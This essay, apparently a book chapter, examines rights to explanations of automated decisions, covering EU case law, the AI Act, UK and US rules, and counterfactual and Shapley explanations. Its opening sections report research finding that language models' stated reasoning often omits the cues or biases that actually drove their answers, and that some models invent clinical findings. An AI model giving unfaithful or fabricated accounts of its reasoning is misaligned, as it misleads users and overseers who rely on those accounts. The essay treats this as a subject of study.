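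Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for after-the-fact justification without them, and found rates from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model acknowledged only a quarter of the planted hints, so its reasoning may be fairly reliable until something in the input pushes it towards an answer.

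The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a related case. If the model says that a patient's age was the reason it ruled out heart disease, for instance, the observer can predict what it would say about a younger patient. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

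gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An observer who improves from 70% to 80% therefore scores 0.10/0.30, or one-third, which is about the highest value among the 18 models. Even at that score, about two-thirds of the observer's errors remained. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about how that model decides.

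### Checking a diagnosis and investigating the system

As with the melanoma software, reasoning doesn't have to be faithful to help a doctor check a diagnosis. Suppose a model diagnoses a clot in the lung and its reasoning mentions a dark gap in the left pulmonary artery. The radiologist can look for the gap herself. If she finds it, she has good evidence of a clot, whatever caused the model to suggest it, and if she doesn't, she has a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

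A radiologist with the right scan in front of her can also notice when a model has invented a finding, but a patient or lawyer who later reads only the reasoning probably can't. Asadi (2026), in *Mirage*, found that leading models readily generate detailed clinical findings for images they were never given. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that further training cut the rate of answers based on missing or unrelated images from 45–88% to 3–18%, although the models then sometimes declined to answer about valid images.

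Unfaithful reasoning can still mislead a radiologist who uses it for checking. For example, the referring doctor's letter might mention suspected lung cancer, and the model might diagnose cancer because of the letter but cite only a shadow on the scan. The radiologist sees the shadow, which could also be an old scar, and takes the model's diagnosis as a second opinion. But she has heard the referring doctor's opinion twice, much as Loomis's judge may have counted the same arrests twice. The risk may be greater when software fetches the patient's record for the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that all 15 models it tested acknowledged a cue less often when it came from a software tool than from the user. Those cues were about preferences rather than diagnoses, so the finding may not apply to medical records.

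An investigator trying to learn why the system gave bad advice is in a worse position than the radiologist. Suppose a hospital finds that its model misses clots more often in women. The model's saved reasoning might list clear arteries and normal oxygen levels in every case, with no mention of sex. Checking those claims against the scans would show that the model was wrong, but not why. The hospital would learn more by rerunning the same cases with only the patient's sex changed. For that, it would need the exact inputs and the same version of the model. It would also have to run each case several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question, as Yu and colleagues found when they ran each patient record five times.

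The same goes for a discrimination claim. Mayne and colleagues describe a moral dilemma in which GPT-5.2 explained that it would not actively cause harm. When they swapped the genders of the people involved, it chose the harmful action, and neither explanation mentioned gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for features that significantly change a model's hiring, loan and university admission decisions but don't appear in its stated reasoning. A rejected applicant can't run this search, so even a legal right to the system's reasons might not get her the evidence she needs.

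Stated reasoning can still help prove discrimination. If it includes a prediction that an applicant is likely to go on maternity leave, her lawyer has a strong lead. But an employer can't clear itself by producing reasoning that covers only her qualifications. Barez and colleagues found that many researchers overlook this limit, since 14 of 35 recent papers on medical AI that used step-by-step reasoning relied on it as an account of how the model worked.

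A radiologist who has checked the model's reasoning can still answer for her diagnosis, because she can point to the gap in the artery and defend her reading of it. She can't say why the model suggested a clot. The hospital and the developer should answer that question, since they can rerun the case.

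## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: the legal right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, whom court papers call CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by another company, which would not explain it. CK therefore had no reasoning to check, unlike a radiologist who can compare a model's reasoning with the scan. Her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. It is much less clear what explanation they can demand when a person has signed the decision.

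### A refusal over €10 a month

The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), then called Bisnode. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to this information when they face automated decisions. D&B went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that anything further was a trade secret.

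D&B had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but D&B sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough. CK then sued in Vienna's administrative court.

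That court saw clear signs that the information was false as well as vague. The information D&B had sent CK showed that she had very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A complaint based on D&B's explanation would therefore have challenged a calculation that had not led to the refusal.

The Vienna court had to order D&B to do something specific, so it appointed an expert to work out what. The expert thought CK needed at least:

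- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that D&B had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data get the same value (for example, if everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same number of points)

With these four items, CK could calculate her own score, but she couldn't tell whether D&B had used the formula it gave her. If D&B had sent the phone operator a score of 20 out of 100 from one formula, then sent CK a different formula that gave her 80, she could do the arithmetic correctly and still not discover that the explanation was wrong.

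The expert therefore also wanted a list of scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the opinion of the Court's Advocate General (an independent adviser), adds that the list had to contain at least 25 comparable cases, with the names left in. If the formula also reproduced those scores, it was probably the real one, but the list would have shown CK the financial details of at least 25 other people.

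### What the Court decided

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. Legal scholars had argued since 2017 about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in its preamble. The Court held that it does. People who face an automated decision may contest it and give their point of view, and the Court reasoned that they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Article 15 therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced.

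The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the process meets that standard. A company can't refuse to explain on the ground that its system is too complicated. The person must at least be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

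A company with an opaque model may find it hard to explain a decision both concisely and accurately. A lender could send applicants the rules of a simpler model that usually imitates its real one. Applicants could understand those rules, but the lender did not apply them, so this explanation probably falls short of the Court's standard, though the Court did not discuss such methods. A counterfactual, which describes a change in the applicant's data that would have led to a different result, can be both short and true. A lender that scores people with a short points table would not have this difficulty, so the ruling gives lenders some reason to prefer interpretable models.

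The Court also dealt with the contradiction in D&B's information. If D&B had not sent CK the profile it made for the phone operator, she could demand that profile as part of her personal data. D&B also had to explain how it arrived at that profile.

Under the opening words of Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them and check that it is correct. This right is separate from the right to an explanation of the logic, and it applies whether software or a person made the decision.

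Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance like this. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's data, as the expert's 25 comparison cases did.

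Loomis had no such procedure. A European court in the Wisconsin court's position could demand the COMPAS formula and have an expert test it in private.

The Vienna court had already pointed out the drawback of this solution, which is that CK can't check the details herself if only the judges see them. That may make it hard for her to contest a decision. The judges may also need help checking the details, since the Vienna court needed an expert just to list what D&B should disclose. Even so, CK is probably better off with an expert who can compare the formula with real scores than with an untested summary from D&B.

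### What the ruling leaves open

The Court did not address the expert's list item by item. It said that a complex formula is not an explanation by itself, but it did not say whether someone can demand the formula in addition to an explanation. It cited official guidelines under which companies do "not necessarily" have to disclose the full algorithm, so a national court might still order disclosure in some cases. Access to the formula matters because a consumer group with a statistician could do far more with it than with a plain-language summary.

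The ruling also leaves open how much weight a trade secret should have against a person's interest in an explanation, so courts in two countries could reach opposite results about the same formula.

False explanations may be the hardest problem. CK's case aroused suspicion because a good credit rating doesn't fit with a refusal. If D&B had sent her plausible but incorrect reasons for a bad score, she would have had no apparent reason to complain. The authority or court that could compare the explanation with the real calculation usually gets involved only after somebody complains. A company therefore runs little risk in sending false but believable explanations, unless a regulator checks some at random.

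The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so the case went back to Vienna for the administrative court to determine what D&B must send. By then more than five years had passed since the 2019 ruling in CK's favour. The Court had paused her case for 14 of those months while it finished another one about credit scores, *SCHUFA Holding*. Few people would litigate for that long over a phone contract, so individual lawsuits are unlikely to do much to enforce the right to an explanation unless consumer groups or regulators take up the cases.

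### When a person signs the decision

CK's right to an explanation depended on whether the refusal counted as an automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It forbids them unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Even then it requires safeguards, which for decisions based on a contract or consent include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

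Read literally, "solely" would exclude any refusal that an employee signs, so a bank could avoid explaining its scores by paying someone to click "confirm". European regulators closed part of this gap by stating in their guidelines that a token human gesture does not count, and the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 went further.

After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, told the applicant the score and roughly how such scores work, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court disagreed. As Richard de la Tour summarises the judgment, producing the score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

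The Court treated the score itself as the decision, even though an employee at the bank may have signed the refusal. This put the duty to explain the score on the agency that produced it. The Court was worried that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the bank usually doesn't know how the score works, and the agency, which does, would say that it decides nothing.

The Court did not say how strongly a firm must rely on the score. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, which made that case easy. In harder cases, counting how often the firm's decisions agree with the score could mislead, because commissioners in Dane County mostly agreed with the risk score even when they hadn't seen it.

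Better evidence would be the firm's instructions to staff, how often staff override the score, and what happens to them when they do. The loan officer in the first example had to justify every exception to his manager, so a court would have good reason to find that his bank drew strongly on the score. But an applicant normally sees none of this evidence, so she may need a court's help just to show that she has a right to an explanation.

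That bank also ran the scoring software itself, whereas the bank in *SCHUFA* received its score from a separate company. It is less certain that the same reasoning applies within a single organisation, but it would be odd if a bank could avoid the rule by buying the software instead of the score.

Article 15 requires organisations to give information about the logic behind a decision "at least" when the decision falls under Article 22. The words "at least" leave some room for a wider right, but in CK's case the Court ruled only on automated decisions. The ruling probably does not cover a judge who weighs a risk score along with everything else in the file, or a doctor who disagrees with a model half the time.

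### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides a right to an explanation even when the decision isn't solely automated. Under *Article 86*, in the current text published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person can demand an explanation if a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

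Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes many uses of AI in hiring, education, credit, benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Most diagnostic software is not on it, because the Act deals with medical devices under a different annex. A patient whose doctor had followed a biased pneumonia model would therefore usually have no claim under Article 86.

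Under Article 86, the bank that refused the woman a loan would have to tell her that the officer had seen a score of 0.73, that the bank's guidance was to refuse above 0.60, and perhaps that nobody had considered an exception. CK's right covers how the score came about, but not necessarily what the officer did with it. However, a bank could describe the score's role accurately without explaining how the software calculated it.

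BEUC, a European consumer organisation that had campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling partly supports this argument, because the Court read a similar requirement into the word "meaningful" in the GDPR. But the Court relied on the GDPR's express right to contest automated decisions, and Article 86 includes no such right.

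It is also uncertain how many decisions Article 86 adds. It applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. The Act's preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on an AI system's output, which sounds much like the decisions *SCHUFA* already covers, those that draw strongly on a score. If courts adopt that reading, Article 86 would add few credit decisions. But the article itself doesn't contain the word "mainly", and a preamble can't narrow a clear provision. The wider reading, which would include decisions where the score was one real influence among several, seems closer to the text.

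### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act applies from 2 August 2026, except where its Article 113 sets another date. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX. The regulation doesn't amend that article or give it a new date, so the right began to apply on 2 August 2026.

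It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Article 6(2), in Section 1 of Chapter III, classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the classification rules were postponed to December 2027 along with the duties. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems, and that a bank doesn't need a technical standard to explain why it refused her.

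The new version of Article 111(2) may be a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems on the market before the postponed rules apply, the Act binds "operators", a term that includes deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. Every scoring system in use today reached the market before December 2027. On a literal reading, then, no bank would owe anyone an Article 86 explanation before that date, and many would not owe one afterwards until they redesigned their systems. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

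This reading makes the August 2026 start date almost pointless, and courts try to avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect. But the wording of Article 111(2) is hard to read any other way, and the legislators could have exempted Article 86 from it. An applicant who needs an explanation now would be wise to rely on the GDPR as well.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

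Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The new rules permit most automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. When judging whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, organisations must consider, among other things, how far it relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

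*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) sets out the safeguards that have applied to significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026. People have the right to be informed about the decision, make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. But Huq points out that these safeguards don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. *SCHUFA* might have covered some of those decisions, but EU rulings made after 2020 don't bind British courts, though judges may consider them.

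The British rule makes some sense, because an applicant already has much of what the safeguards are meant to provide if the loan officer phones her, listens to her and can change the result. But he still can't tell her why the score was 0.73. Her legal claim to the safeguards also gets weaker the more carefully he works, even though a bad score can mislead a careful officer too.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a stricter standard. Crick (2026) reports in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee said having a "human in the loop" is not enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

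Few reviewers would meet the committee's standard if it were taken literally, since wrong advice swayed even trained clinicians and radiologists who were free to ignore it. A more practical test would be whether reviewers catch errors.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, also found that people often don't know that AI is affecting them. The committee complained that developers can pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot and prevent harm, and it called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to respond, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments.

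### The duty to inquire

Someone affected by a public body's decision may have another argument, whether or not a human helped make the decision. Huq points to the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 case in which the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had ordered a council near Manchester to go ahead with abolishing its selective schools. Lord Diplock explained that a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information he needs to answer it.

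When an official uses AI, this duty concerns what he knew when he signed the decision. If he stopped someone's benefits because a system had flagged her, a court could ask whether he knew what the flag meant, how often such flags were wrong and whether anything in her file contradicted it. Not knowing would count against him. Under the data protection rules, by contrast, his involvement might deprive her of the safeguards. The sentencing judge in *Loomis*, who did not know which population the software had compared the defendant with, would have been open to a similar challenge.

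The duty is weaker than it sounds. The public body decides how much to investigate, and courts intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought that investigation sufficient. People usually have to bring a claim promptly and within three months, which is difficult if they don't know that software was involved. If they win, the court normally tells the body to decide again, and the body may reach the same result. The duty doesn't apply to private banks or employers.

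In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached a related duty, the duty to consider equality, because it had never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but said it did not excuse the police. A public body would do better to ask for such information before buying the software, when it can still choose another supplier.

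### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A statement that she fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards is not enough.

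The rule applies whether software or a person made the decision, and the official commentary covers lenders that use both. If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. The lender has to give the real reasons even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious to the applicant. The American rule is similar in this way to the European requirement to explain the principles "actually applied".

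It requires much less detail, though. The commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence", for instance, without saying whether the time was too short or how much longer would have been enough.

| | Does it apply if a person decides? | Who must explain | What they must explain |
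|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | If the person's role is a token one, or the firm draws strongly on a score | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which may be the credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, if the decision is based on a listed system's output | The deployer | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
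| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Only if the person's involvement is not meaningful | The organisation responsible for the decision | Information about the decision |
| US Regulation B | Yes | The lender | The specific principal reasons |

In the United States, the bank's letter to the loan applicant with another customer's debt on her file would probably satisfy Regulation B by citing her high debts, but she still wouldn't know that one of them was not hers. If a credit bureau had made the mistake, a separate law would entitle her to a free copy of its report and let her dispute it, but here the bank had mixed up its own customers. In the EU or Britain, by contrast, she could ask the bank for the personal data it held about her, find the debt and have it corrected. She wouldn't need to prove that the decision was automated or learn anything about the formula, but she would have to think of asking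 for the data.

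## Counterfactual explanations: what a refused applicant can do with them

The Court of Justice thought it might be enough to tell CK how a change in her data would have changed the result. Eight years earlier, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that firms tell people the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it if he had earned £45,000. He can understand this without knowing anything about the model. But it mainly helps someone who accepts the refusal and wants to do better next time, and is much less useful if the bank refused him by mistake.

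### The smallest change

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and approves anyone who gets at least 60 points:

score = 2 × income (€1,000s) − 3 × debt (€1,000s) + 5 × years at current address

An applicant earns €35,000, owes €8,000 and has lived at her address for two years. She scores 70 − 24 + 10 = 56, so the bank refuses her. She would have reached the required 60 with €2,000 more income, €1,333 less debt or about ten more months at her address.

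To choose among such alternatives, a computer looks for the altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the applicant's real data, and x′ is the altered version.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output she wants (here, 60).
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real and the altered data.
- λ sets the penalty for missing the target.

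The computer finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target. Developers train many models with much the same calculation, except that training changes the model's weights and keeps the data fixed.

Changes in euros and months cannot be added directly, so Wachter and colleagues calculate the distance d by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results. To get the MAD for income, the bank finds the median income, works out how far each applicant's income is from it, and takes the median of those differences. Suppose the MAD is €10,000 for income, €2,000 for debt and three years for time at an address.

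| Change that would bring the score to 60 | Distance |
|---|---|
| €2,000 more income | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20 |
| About ten more months at her address | 0.8 ÷ 3 = 0.27 |
| €1,333 less debt | 1.33 ÷ 2 = 0.67 |

The bank would therefore tell her about income. If the MAD for income were €5,000, that distance would be 0.40, and the bank would tell her about her address instead, even though neither she nor the formula had changed.

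This measure tends to produce explanations that change only one or two features. If the bank instead squared the changes without dividing them by anything, the closest alternative would combine about €210 more income, €320 less debt and six more months at her address, which is harder to explain and to act on.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data coded white as 0 and black as 1, but their first attempts produced impossible students, some with a race of 0.3 or −1.0 and one with a grade average of 8.4. A better distance measure kept the grades realistic, and they restricted race to 0 or 1. The counterfactuals for black students then changed their race to white, which is good evidence that race affected the predictions. But a counterfactual that doesn't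 change race doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it shows only one of the changes that would have altered the prediction.

The proposal appealed to lawyers because it seemed to avoid a legal dispute. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues thought that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and they proposed counterfactuals as something firms could provide anyway, even when a person had taken part in the decision. The proposal could appeal to firms too, because they only have to run the model, not explain its thousands or millions of weights, and one counterfactual reveals little about a secret formula or how to cheat it.

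When a loan officer makes the decision, the bank can calculate that €2,000 more income would have raised the applicant's score to 60, but it cannot calculate whether the officer would then have approved the loan.

### Shapley values and LIME

The bank could instead give the applicant a feature attribution. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a common way to divide the credit or blame among the features. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates them with a shared taxi. If Alice orders it, the fare is $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob orders it, the fare is $15 because his passenger rating is worse, and adding Alice costs another $5. Alice therefore adds either $10 or $5, and her Shapley value is the average, $7.50. Bob adds either $10 or $15, so his is $12.50.

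For the loan, the bank starts with an average applicant, who earns €40,000, owes €6,000, has lived at the same address for five years and scores 87. It replaces these values with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and notes how the score changes. It then averages each feature's effect over every possible order of replacement. The order makes no difference here because the formula adds up points, but it can matter a lot in a model where, for example, debt counts for more when income is low. The SHAP method approximates Shapley values for models with too many features to try every order.

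| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €35,000 | €40,000 | −10 |
| Debt | €8,000 | €6,000 | −6 |
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | −15 |
| Score | 56 | 87 | −31 |

According to the attribution, her short time at her address lowered her score the most, while the counterfactual mentions only income. Both are true, because the attribution compares her with an average applicant and the counterfactual describes a small change that would gain her four points.

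LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), another popular method, makes up many applicants who resemble the real one, runs them through the model, and finds the weighted sum that best fits the results. It would recover this bank's weights of 2, −3 and 5, because the bank's formula is already a weighted sum.

With other models, the weights depend on how similar the made-up applicants are to the real one. Suppose income above €40,000 earned no extra points. LIME would give income a weight of 2 if it used incomes within €1,000 of the applicant's, but about 1.4 if it used incomes spread evenly up to €20,000 either side of hers. Wachter and colleagues warn that such local models can give widely varying estimates even with only one feature.

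Robbins (2025) argues in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that nobody can tell whether explanations of this kind are faithful. He compares them to a translation from German, which you can't assess if you don't know German. This is somewhat overstated, because a bank can at least measure how closely LIME's weighted sum matches the model's outputs for similar applicants. But, as Rudin warned, an explanation that matches the outputs can still give the wrong reasons. A counterfactual avoids this difficulty because it claims only that certain changes to the applicant's data would change the model's decision, and the bank can check that by running the altered data through the model once.

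Now suppose the bank recorded the applicant's debt as €8,000 when she owes €6,000. Her correct score is 70 − 18 + 10 = 62, so she should have got the loan. The advice about income and the list of points both accurately describe what the formula did with the recorded data, but neither shows that the refusal was a mistake.

### How a bank could choose a flattering explanation

The bank could also mislead her without saying anything false. Suppose it is embarrassed about how heavily it penalises people who have moved recently. It could compare her with an applicant who only just qualified, scoring 60 with an income of €35,000, debts of €5,000 and one year at the same address. In that comparison, she loses nine points for debt and gains five for her time at her address. The bank could then tell her that her debts were the problem and that her time at her address had counted in her favour.

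It could do the same with counterfactuals by reporting the one about income and leaving out the one about her address. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this kind of selection. In one of their examples, an employer's model would have accepted a candidate, Kenji, if he had had another year of experience or if he had been white, and the employer would rather tell him about the experience.

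Requiring firms to report the smallest change wouldn't solve this, because the way a firm chooses to measure distance affects which change is smallest. Requiring them to report the main reason wouldn't solve it either. Huang and Grote point out that Kenji has grounds for complaint if his race made the difference, even if something else mattered more.

Reporting every suspicious counterfactual could take a lot of work, because the employer would have to test combinations of prohibited features as well as each one alone. For example, a model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With five prohibited yes-or-no features, there are 31 tests to run, and with ten there are 1,023.

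A regulator could stop a bank from picking a different method for each awkward case by fixing the comparison group and the distance measure in advance. But the resulting explanation could still leave out what a particular applicant needs to know.

### Justification, recourse and contestation

Explanations often disappoint because people expect one statement to serve several purposes. Huang and Grote distinguish three: justification, recourse and contestation.

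Justification concerns whether the bank should use the model at all. The bank and the developer have to show that it is accurate and fair enough across all applicants, which is mostly work for experts. A clear formula is not enough to justify a model, because a rule can be easy to understand and still unacceptable. Babic and colleagues imagine an otherwise fair and transparent system for allocating donated organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car.

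An applicant seeking recourse accepts the refusal as correct and wants the next application to succeed. Counterfactuals suit this purpose better than any other, but they can still give poor advice, because changing one thing in real life often changes another. Suppose she moves to another city for a job that pays €2,000 more. The extra income earns her four points, but her time at her address falls to zero, which loses her ten, so her score drops from 56 to 50. The bank's counterfactual was true, but it assumed that only her income would change. Huang and Grote describe research that tries to recommend actions instead, using a model of how one feature affects another. To use such a model, the bank would need to know a good deal about applicants' lives.

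Contesting a refusal means challenging a decision the bank has already made. The applicant and the bank now have opposing interests, and she usually has to find the mistake herself. If the bank has recorded her debt wrongly, following advice to earn €2,000 more would mean working to make up for the bank's error.

Recourse and contestation also often require different facts. The applicant needs to know about things she can change, such as her debts, if she wants recourse, but about things like race and age, which she mostly can't change, if she wants to contest the decision as discriminatory. One counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

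Sometimes the right counterfactual would expose a mistake in the data. If the bank had told the applicant she would have qualified with debts below €6,667, she would have known something was wrong, because she owes only €6,000. But the bank has no way to know it should choose this counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case in which a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because of a mistake about her debts. They conclude that the bank would do better to show her its record of her finances and ask whether it is correct.

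### The case for a right to an explanation

*The Right to Explanation* offers the best-known philosophical argument that institutions owe people explanations. Vredenburgh thinks people have a right to something if it protects an important interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and doesn't burden others too much. Explanations protect an interest in informed self-advocacy, which includes planning around the rules (roughly, recourse) and getting mistakes corrected (roughly, contestation).

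One of her examples is the school system in Washington, D.C., which used a model's ratings when deciding which teachers to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the ratings. Sarah Bax, who taught maths there, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

Vredenburgh, however, wants institutions to explain what generally causes good outcomes, such as repaying a loan, so that people can plan. She also wants them to state their rules and why the rules are appropriate, so that people can challenge decisions. Neither explanation is a counterfactual about a model's output. Some employers use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. A candidate who learns only that she was rejected because of her credit score may not know that the employer used it this way, or that it is doubtful whether credit scores indicate trustworthiness.

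She also argues that knowing the general rule a system uses can be enough to expose individual mistakes. An Australian government system for detecting benefit overpayments assumed that people earned their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six appeared to earn $1,000 every fortnight, including when he was out of work and entitled to benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see why their debt notices were wrong without an explanation of each notice.

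This is a good example, but it involved a bad rule that affected many people in the same way. Publishing the loan formula would not help the applicant whose debt the bank recorded wrongly unless she could also see her record.

### The objections

Taylor doubts that complex models can yield the explanations people want. Even when people know which factor made the difference to a decision, they often want to know why it mattered. A bank might count a long history of loans in an applicant's favour because it shows that they handle credit responsibly, or merely because it correlates with being rich, and the second reason seems less fair. Taylor thinks it makes little sense to ask the software for its reasons, since it has none. The company may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

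Counterfactuals partly answer the objection about complexity, because a bank can calculate them without understanding the model, but they don't answer the objection about reasons. A bank that chose to include years at an address can still explain why, and if it can't, it should probably leave the feature out. Taylor's objection is much harder to answer when a model has found its own patterns among thousands of features, because nobody may have chosen any of them for a reason.

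Taylor also warns that a right to explanation would require far more openness than anyone demanded of bank managers. She proposes judging systems by their outcomes instead, which works well for finding bias across many decisions, such as a consistent preference for the rich. But this does not help an applicant whose debt is recorded incorrectly in a system that treats people well on the whole, and Taylor accepts that it is unclear how well this approach can protect people's control over their own lives.

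Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, concede that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision. They think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. The case of the wrong debt partly supports their view, because the applicant needs access to her data but could do without an explanation of the model. But rarity is a weak argument by itself. Most convictions are correct, and we still give everyone a right to appeal because those who need it can't be identified in advance. The burden the right imposes when it turns out to be unnecessary also matters.

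Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo object that most people couldn't use the explanations because, as Huang and Grote summarise their argument, interpreting one correctly takes statistical training and knowledge of the field. They want independent institutions to establish that a model is safe, much as regulators do for medicines.

Huang and Grote show that a counterfactual explanation can be easy to understand but hard to use. Such explanations seem easy to understand because children learn, between the ages of five and twelve, to reason about what might have happened. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply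 to him. To argue this, he has to know about iron in food, anaemia and his own disorder.

Vredenburgh proposes giving people free help from experts, like the caseworkers who help people deal with welfare offices. This would make explanations much more useful, but it would also cost considerably more than having a computer generate a sentence.

### An error somewhere nearby

Even with expert help, the usual explanations may not show that a particular decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to work out what someone can prove with these explanations. They judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards, because most disputes never reach a court and the applicant has to persuade the bank instead.

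The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who they are, so it estimates each person's chance of repaying and lends if the chance is high enough. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid the loan, or because the bank underestimated her chance of repaying, which was above its limit given her true data. She could win her case by showing either.

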